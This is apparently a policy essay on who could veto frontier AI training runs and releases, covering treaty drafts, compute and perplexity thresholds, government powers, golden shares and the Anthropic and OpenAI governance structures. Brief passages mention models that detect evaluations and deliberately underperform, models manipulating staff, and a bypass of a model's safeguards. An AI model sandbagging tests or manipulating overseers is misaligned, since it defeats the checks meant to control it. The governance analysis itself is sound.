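Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run. They would contact one designated colleague, who would carry out the instruction and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run paused would require a written justification within the hour, then approval from increasingly senior people as time went on. The US president could also order a halt alone.

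A civilian board of technical experts, given binding authority by Congress, would decide whether to restart. It would decide less serious, reversible matters, such as approving a new way of testing models, by simple majority. It would need a supermajority to resume a run after a pause, to put a new model to work inside the project, or to let the project past each of a series of checkpoints, including one before training begins. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If the board couldn't agree that it was, the project wouldn't take the step.

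Someone who opposed the project could sabotage it by repeatedly stopping it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this risk and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause and others must review the request quickly. She thinks letting staff stop the project immediately is more cautious, because nobody can yet rule out a loss of control within hours. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

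She does not specify the size of the supermajority, which could determine whether it has any effect. One of her models for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and at most three can come from the same party. On a five-member board, a two-thirds rule requires four votes, so at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree to any risky step. But a 60% rule requires three votes, the same as a simple majority, so three members from the president's party could make every decision themselves. Under either rule, the board would be American, with no seat for any other state.

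### What a compute limit misses

Andrea Miotti, who also worked on the MAGIC proposal, drafted an earlier, much simpler treaty with a similar limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Each state would regulate its own developers between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so no country would need another's consent for a run in that range.

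The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the prohibition limit. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an agency, which would later adjust the limits and could lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that this was safe. The articles on the conference and the agency contain no voting rule. If the parties disagreed about lowering the limit, it would presumably stay at 10²⁴ FLOP.

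This would gradually relax the limit. Miotti's treaty recognises that dangerous systems will take less computation to train as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what had taken 10²⁶ at the start. A country that wanted looser limits would only have to keep refusing to change them. This is also a reason for the November draft's controversial ban on research into better training methods. Without that ban, the draft's two vetoes would protect a limit that became less effective every year.

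Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold in one step. A comparable discovery could make a permitted run dangerous before any council had met to discuss it. A limit on training also doesn't cover computation that a developer uses later, for instance by letting a finished model reason for longer about each problem.

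A developer might also try to avoid inspection by using fewer chips. The November draft would leave at most sixteen H100s unmonitored. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost two years on that hardware, which is probably long enough to discourage most people. But with a method ten times as efficient, the same chips could match the results of that run in about ten weeks.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they propose limiting the computation used to train it because a developer can estimate that before the run starts.

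### Measuring what a model can do

The alternative is to hold the vote when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. Those limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

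To locate the thresholds, they suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually appeared, then over a text of N tokens its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

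and its perplexity is e to the power L. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it faced a coin toss each time.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier and published the company's scores. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the test text came from OpenAI's internal code, which the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, ordinary perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model.

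Perplexity has two advantages over FLOP as a trigger. It reflects gains from better training methods, so those gains would not loosen the limit as they would with FLOP. Inspectors could also measure it repeatedly during a run and stop the run when it reached the limit. The November draft would already let the technical body request copies of a partly trained model, which it could test on its own secret text. Without such access, the state holding the veto would have to trust the developer's figures.

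But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later training can make a model far more capable without improving its score. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges, with step-by-step reasoning as the main example. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they came almost three years apart and reasoning models arrived in between. If he is right, a perplexity limit would have missed some of the most important progress of those years.

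A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may explain part of that flat stretch. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model's score can get worse even if the model does not. Differences in tokens also make it hard to compare companies' models. Microsoft was able to report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might have to report the error per byte of text instead. That would correct for differences in tokens, but the scores would still depend on the choice of test text. A model trained mainly on biology could do badly on OpenAI's code and still help someone make a pathogen.

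It is also unclear where to set the limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. No one knows the lowest possible score either. As models approach it, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a slightly loose limit could allow a very large jump in ability.

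Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid some of these problems, since they measure what people are worried about. But Hastings-Woodhouse discusses evidence that models can detect when they are being tested and may deliberately perform badly, so a vote that depended on such a test might never take place. Even an accurate result arrives after the developer has trained at least part of the model, when a thief could already steal the weights.

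It is probably best to use more than one trigger. Permission to start a run has to depend on FLOP or some other forecast, while perplexity and tests of ability can show when a run should stop. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports on a regular schedule, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computation. When she wrote, OpenAI's own rules called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

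OpenAI's proposal, however, would not give anyone a veto. Its essay leaves "society" to decide how far AI should surpass people but proposes no body to make that decision. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that his proposal leaves open who would check that a developer had met the conditions for going further. Altman called the limits on superintelligence a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. The most important missing detail for a state that wanted a say is who votes.

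### The calls for an international agency

Political leaders have left the same gap. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a call at the United Nations for control of frontier AI. It asks member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

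The call does not specify a voting rule or what the states could decide once they had met, and it leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that it does not openly ask for a slowdown. Hindustan Times counted 22 leaders who had endorsed the call, and noted that those of the US, China, Britain and France had not. Those four countries are among the five that would have permanent seats under MIRI's September draft, and include both countries that would have vetoes under the November draft.

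Other proposals that week also left open who would vote. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, describes a UN-backed scientific panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to require a licence before a system is developed and another before it is released. Each government could then refuse a system without a joint vote of states.

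An institution that did no more than convene states would give them less power than either MIRI draft gives its council. If its thresholds depended on a model's measured abilities, states would meet only after the model existed. If they then failed to agree, the developer could continue.

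## Vetoes held by a single government

A government can block an AI developer without a treaty if it already has some power over the company. It can ban a training run or release by law, close its market to the finished model, or use a special share to veto certain company decisions.

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Germany. The United States can forbid the training, because the company and the data centre are both subject to American law. Germany, acting through the EU, can only keep the model from customers in Europe. By then the model exists, and the company can sell it elsewhere or use it for its own research. A government's special share in the company would still apply if the company moved its next training run to Abu Dhabi, but it would not bind competitors.

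### What governments can block in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

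This power covers release but not training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that plans to sell in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission may therefore hear about a large run while it is still going, but it has no clear power to stop it.

The threat of losing European customers might still make a developer more careful during training. The effect depends on where the developer expects to make its money. A company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU has a lot to lose. But if a new model is most valuable for speeding up the company's own research, the company can use it for that in California even if Europeans can't buy it.

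The US government has used export controls to similar effect. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards for public use, and someone had found a way around them. The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both versions for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

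The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed to get approval. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this kind of arrangement permanent.

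The June order applied to the use of a finished model, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept training the next one. A similar order covering an unfinished model would disrupt training at any company that employs many foreign researchers, but it would not forbid the training run.

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the government no veto over training or release. It calls for companies to adopt internal controls and accept outside scrutiny, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment to self-police. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord. But according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

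### Extending the veto to training

Amodei's proposals have moved from controls on release towards controls on training. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that political institutions were reacting far too slowly to AI. He wanted outside experts to test frontier models before release, much as regulators test aircraft and medicines. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) lists four kinds of risk that would count: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

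On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way of controlling the overall pace of progress. The risk assessments would also cover models that a company trained or used internally. InfoCom reports that, under the last principle, the government could in certain conditions block a model's training or use if its abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

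Internal use matters because a company can use a new model to help build its successor months before any customer sees it. If a government could only block releases, the model it was examining might already have helped to train a more dangerous one. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model in this way. Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own. Its period is presumably shorter because a company that waits three months alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would make them wait too.

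Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay restrains training, but Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposed tests and audits but doubts they would be effective. A company that wanted to mislead the government could write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed little. He also thinks that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A government that relied on these reports and evaluators would have trouble using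 its veto against the companies it most needed to restrain.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens before the government decides. A company that needed a licence would have to wait for it before starting a training run, but if the law only let the government intervene, the run might finish before officials decided. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* favours the stricter approach for releases, with an independent evaluation before any frontier model goes on sale.

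A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan applies the second approach to releases. Licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If they found one too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The government would have to win its case, which protects well against a careless official. But a lawsuit can last longer than a training run, so a version that covered training would need to let the court order a halt at the start of the case.

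OpenAI has been less willing to give outsiders a veto. It argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments should ultimately determine the rules for AI, and that no one company should decide how fast AI advances. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a plan OpenAI published eight days before Amodei's June proposal would not let the evaluator block a deployment.

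Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want a fixed prohibition, and have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

### Golden shares

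A government can also get a veto through company law. A golden share lets its owner veto specified decisions, regardless of how much of the company the owner holds. Britain used golden shares in the 1980s so that it could block certain takeovers of the state-owned companies it was selling.

The US government gained veto rights over some of US Steel's decisions in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. The government holds these rights through a single share that pays no dividends. US Steel needs the government's consent to change its name, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or cut the investment that Nippon Steel had promised. It also needs consent to close or idle certain plants before agreed dates. Donald Trump exercises these rights while he is president, and they pass to the Treasury and Commerce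 departments when he leaves office.

The share had an effect within three months. US Steel had decided to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, where about 800 people worked. Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his rights to prevent this. US Steel reversed the decision without a formal veto, because it knew the government could cast one.

A golden share in an AI company could require the government's consent for training runs above a certain number of FLOP, and for releasing model weights or moving them abroad. The share would do little to stop a training run that the company kept secret, so the government would also need a right to information.

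The US government could demand the share in US Steel because the company needed approval for a foreign takeover. An AI company that was not being sold would have less reason to agree, although the government could offer it contracts or help with electricity supplies. The government would also have to make a separate deal with every developer, and the veto would not apply to any developer it missed or to a new company started by researchers who left. A law covering all developers would avoid this problem.

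### Why a 5% stake is not a veto

Most of the 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI companies are about sharing the profits. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) distinguishes forms of ownership that redistribute economic gains from those that strengthen public oversight.

Sanders introduced a bill last summer that would take half of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chipmakers, and pay the proceeds to Americans every year. A few weeks later, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI's Sam Altman met officials and proposed giving the government a stake, reportedly 5%.

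An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of the profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion by late November, so a 5% stake in a company that size would be worth about $65 billion. But with 5% of the votes, the government could block a resolution alone only if the resolution needed more than 95% to pass. The government would need half the votes to block a resolution that required a simple majority, and more than a third to block one that required two-thirds.

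Even a much larger stake might not help, because shareholders rarely vote on when to start a training run or release a model. Managers make those decisions and answer to the board. Shareholders elect the directors and approve mergers and changes to the charter. A shareholder who objects to a manager's decision has to replace the directors, which takes time and many votes. Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also give another body special rights over who sits on the board.

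In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, twice the share reported for OpenAI. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Its more than 400 million Intel shares therefore give it less say over the company than a single share gives it over the closure of a steel plant.

If Sanders's 50% carried votes, however, the government could defeat any resolution that needed a majority and would need few allies to choose the board. But ownership would also give it a financial reason not to use this power. If blocking a release cut the value of a $1.3 trillion company by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose $6.5 billion and one with 50% would lose $65 billion. A golden share without dividends avoids this conflict of interest.

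### Foreign owners without a veto

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed using share ownership to give the rest of the world a stake in AGI. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more private companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments. The host country would regulate the companies and could add legal protections to reassure foreign shareholders.

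An advantage of the model is that it relies on existing institutions. Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November 2026, so a Dutch pension fund can buy some without waiting for a treaty. The fund's claim on the profits would also be somewhat safer than a promise made only to the Dutch government. To cheat the fund, the US government would have to treat foreign shareholders worse than American ones, which could scare investors away from other American companies. It might take that risk if its lead in AI were large enough, so the commitment problem would be milder but would remain.

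But the fund would have no veto. Under Bostrom's model, only the company or its host government could block development. Foreign investors could in theory buy enough voting shares to elect a board that would stop a training run. The US would probably prevent this, since it can already review and block purchases that would give foreign investors control of a sensitive company.

### Arbitrary power, political pressure and innovation

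The Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, two free-market think tanks in Washington, are among the critics of this kind of government power. Writers at Cato object that a government stake in a company lets officials put political aims ahead of sound business decisions. Writers at R Street have argued that requiring AI developers to get permission would give regulators too much discretion and slow innovation.

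The June order against Anthropic supports the worry about arbitrary power. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and the public never learned what standard the model had to meet. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) presents the episode as further evidence that the US needs a more stable regulatory system. On this view, the lack of a proper law did not protect the company, since officials used a power designed for something else.

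A law can make arbitrary decisions harder. Amodei would restrict the veto to a few serious risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. Third Way wants any decision to block or release a model to be temporary and reversible. The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2002, when it struck down a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the government had not set out precise grounds for using it. On the same day, it upheld Belgian golden shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister had to make any objection within a strict time limit, give reasons and defend them in court if the company appealed.

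These rules would help less against political pressure. The US government obtained its golden share in US Steel through a national security review, but used it to protect jobs in Illinois. A president could similarly approve a dangerous model because its developer was an ally, or delay a safe one because its developer was not.

The United States can no longer take its traditional approach, which would be to give the veto to an independent agency whose head the president could not easily dismiss. *The Unitary Executive at the Border (and Beyond)* (Walker 2026) explains that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled the precedent that had allowed Congress to protect such officials. An American AI regulator would therefore probably have to answer to the president. Judges are still independent, which is a good reason to let a court review the decision, or make it, as the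 Obernolte-Trahan bill would.

Even an honest regulator needs people who understand the models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer doubts that the Trump administration could soon produce a good safety standard. Much of the staff at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was reportedly under orders to stop work for part of the period after Mythos appeared. The writer still agrees that the risks are serious and that the government must address them.

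The argument about innovation is harder to settle. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for slow bureaucracy. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but a three-month delay is a bigger setback in AI than in most of those industries, because a model can be out of date within a year. The delay is easier to justify if it applies only to the few models that could do great harm. It also sets the US back less if China is well behind, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting tighter export controls.

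Critics also worry that large companies will use regulation to keep out small ones. Amodei says Anthropic tries to do the opposite by supporting rules that exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. These exemptions would protect most start-ups, but a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

### What an American veto does for everyone else

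If the US government stops a training run that might have led to a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, people in other countries are safer too. They benefit without a vote, as long as the danger to Americans is great enough for the government to act.

The US can allow a training run that is expected to do the world more harm than good if Americans get most of the benefits and foreigners bear most of the risk. Suppose a run would bring benefits worth 10 to the US and 2 to everyone else, with expected harm of 5 to the US and 15 to everyone else. The US would come out 5 ahead and allow the run. Other countries would lose 13, so the world as a whole would lose 8. If foreigners owned enough shares to move 3 of the American benefits abroad, they would still lose 10, and the US would still come out 2 ahead and allow the run.

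Washington could also use its veto against foreigners. The June order cut off their access to a powerful model because of their nationality, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't easily separate the two groups. In a longer dispute, the company would have had time to build a nationality check and could then have served only Americans.

A veto over training held by the US government could make it easier for other countries to get one. If the US promised the Dutch government a say over the most dangerous training runs, it would need the legal power to make American companies stop them. A president might try to stretch emergency powers to cover this, but the companies could challenge him in court. A law like the one Amodei proposes would provide that power, and its waiting period would give the Dutch two or three months to object, though the US could still ignore their objections.

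## Public-interest charters that shareholders cannot easily change

A veto written into a company's charter needs no law or treaty, but later shareholders may want to remove it if it costs them money. In an ordinary company, the directors and shareholders with a majority of the votes can together change almost anything in the charter.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried in quite different ways to make their promises harder to repeal. Both are Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines much of what their charters can do.

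### Four ways to protect a purpose

If the founders of a Delaware AI company want it to stay careful after they sell most of their shares, they can write a public purpose into the charter, let a separate body choose some of the directors, give that body a special class of shares, and make the charter harder to amend.

A public purpose in a company's charter does little by itself. Delaware lets a company become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a purpose stated in the charter. Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting this balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If criminals used the company's model to attack a Dutch hospital, the hospital could not sue on this ground unless it owned enough shares. Even a shareholder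 would probably lose, because the directors only have to make an informed decision, free of conflicts of interest, that a sensible person could approve. The purpose is also fairly easy to remove. Since 2020, removing it has taken only the directors' approval and a simple majority of the shareholders' votes, unless the charter requires more.

A separate body that chooses directors can defend the company's purpose without going to court, by replacing directors who ignore it. But anyone who can rewrite that body's own founding documents can take away its independence without changing the company's charter.

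The body usually holds its right through a special class of shares. Delaware law gives each class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class's rights, so a trust that owns the whole class can block the amendment. A merger can bypass this protection, because Delaware courts don't treat a merger as an amendment. A well-drafted charter therefore also requires the body's consent to mergers that would have the same effect.

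The founders can also require a supermajority to amend the charter. If shareholders need 75% of the votes to delete the purpose, Delaware law stops them from first abolishing the 75% rule with a simple majority. Since the directors must propose an amendment before shareholders can vote on it, a body that chooses most of the directors can usually block amendments.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale of its shares in November, describes a company that combines several of these devices. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the company's Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It chooses four of the seven (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*,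 2026). The stock pays nothing and has no vote on general shareholder matters. The trust should have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company called Founder LLC, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The percentage stays the same no matter how many shares Anthropic sells. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can normally decide how to use the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders.

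The founders cannot use their 50.1% to choose or remove the trust's directors. They also could not normally amend the charter alone, because when all seven board seats are filled, at least one director chosen by the trust would have to support the proposal.

The founders may keep their power even after several of them are no longer eligible. According to InfoCom, the share starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes it back without payment. The trust would then keep its four directors, and the public shareholders would elect the other three.

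It is harder to establish how the trust could lose its own power. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original terms, which allowed changes in three ways:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
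- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The route through the directors should have closed when the trust gained its fourth seat. The stockholders' override was designed as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and the supermajority it required was to grow over time.

The company's charter did not contain this override in the weeks before the share sale. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found that turning Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any provision for dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to another unpublished document, a voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors.

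The share sale seems to have changed who can override the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Anthropic created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says this stock carries votes on specified protections. An override would therefore most likely combine the founders' votes with a separate vote of the employees. If a simple majority of the general votes is enough, the public shareholders could not prevent an override, because the founders hold that majority.

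If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust are those whose work it exists to supervise. One advantage over the 2023 terms is that outside investors could not remove the trust merely to raise profits. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its mission and might refuse to help remove the trust. But most also own shares, so they would be weighing the mission against their own money.

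### What the trust could do about a training run

The trust itself cannot stop a training run. Popular AI reports that it has no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. The trust can only choose directors who could do these things.

Suppose a test halfway through a training run produces alarming results and Anthropic's managers want to continue. The trustees would first have to find out. They could then try to persuade the four directors they had chosen. If those directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could order the managers to stop. Finding four suitable people might take weeks, and the run might be over by then.

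The trust gets advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A right to advance notice of large training runs would give the trustees more time.

The trustees also have to use their powers. In early October, loops counted only three directors chosen by the trust, because one had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left a board of six, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. He could therefore have won a vote against all the trust's directors if his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the investors' director had sided with him.

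The trust may not be looking for dangerous training runs. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be good at managing risk, but they would depend on Anthropic's researchers to explain what a test result meant.

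The prospectus also does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's outside body has more direct power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, later built a business inside it, and turned that business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and controls it through special Class N stock.

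OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities, and they used this power to demand changes. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list the concessions they obtained.

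The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them. In both documents, "sole" applies only to the power to appoint, so other shareholders might also be able to remove directors. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, which would make this matter less.

The Foundation also has consent rights in the strict sense. The business needs its written approval to:

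- change its public purpose
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock, or (with some exceptions) other shares that vote on directors
- change its corporate governance guidelines
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N stock, including through a merger

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee makes decisions about particular models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security issues, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not profits. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls this requirement "critical". Anthropic's directors must balance their company's mission and profits.

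It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. The California memorandum specifically mentions halting releases, but it also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, including how it develops models. The committee could argue that this covers starting a run without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's managers could reply that the committee's strongest power is to halt a release. The answer may depend on the contract that creates the approval right. OpenAI has to give that contract to California's attorney general.

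The default also favours release. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's safety framework has the chief executive, or someone he designates, decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but if it does nothing, the model is apparently released.

OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum alone, because ending it requires both parties' written consent. This makes the conditions harder to change than a rule that OpenAI's own boards could repeal. A court in San Francisco settles disputes. Anthropic has no equivalent agreement with a public official. The original terms of its trust allowed the company and large, long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust, but gave the public no such right.

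But the Foundation could give up its power. Its consent rights last only while it holds the Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the mission of the business or a cut in its own rights. The 21 days start only once the notice is complete, and the Foundation has to pay reasonable costs for experts to review the plan. But the attorney general has no veto, so to prevent the change he would have to persuade a court that it broke the law or the agreement.

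The Foundation may also be reluctant to oppose the business. Delaware required only two of its directors to stay off the company's board, one of whom is the committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But many of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calls the nonprofit's control "illusory", since the nonprofit has no record of imposing its values on the business.

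### DeepMind, Altman's dismissal and the dropped pledge

The founders of DeepMind, a British AI company, sought legal protection too late, after Google had bought the company in 2014. They spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure within Google, according to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021. They thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One idea was to use a legal form designed for nonprofits. Google ended the talks in 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

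DeepMind's founders could have refused to sell in 2014, but once Google owned the company and paid for its research, it had little reason to give them a veto. The Dutch government similarly loses much of its leverage once it has delivered its machines. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the outside bodies were set up while investors still needed the founders.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Investors also wanted Altman back. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, had led to the dismissal.

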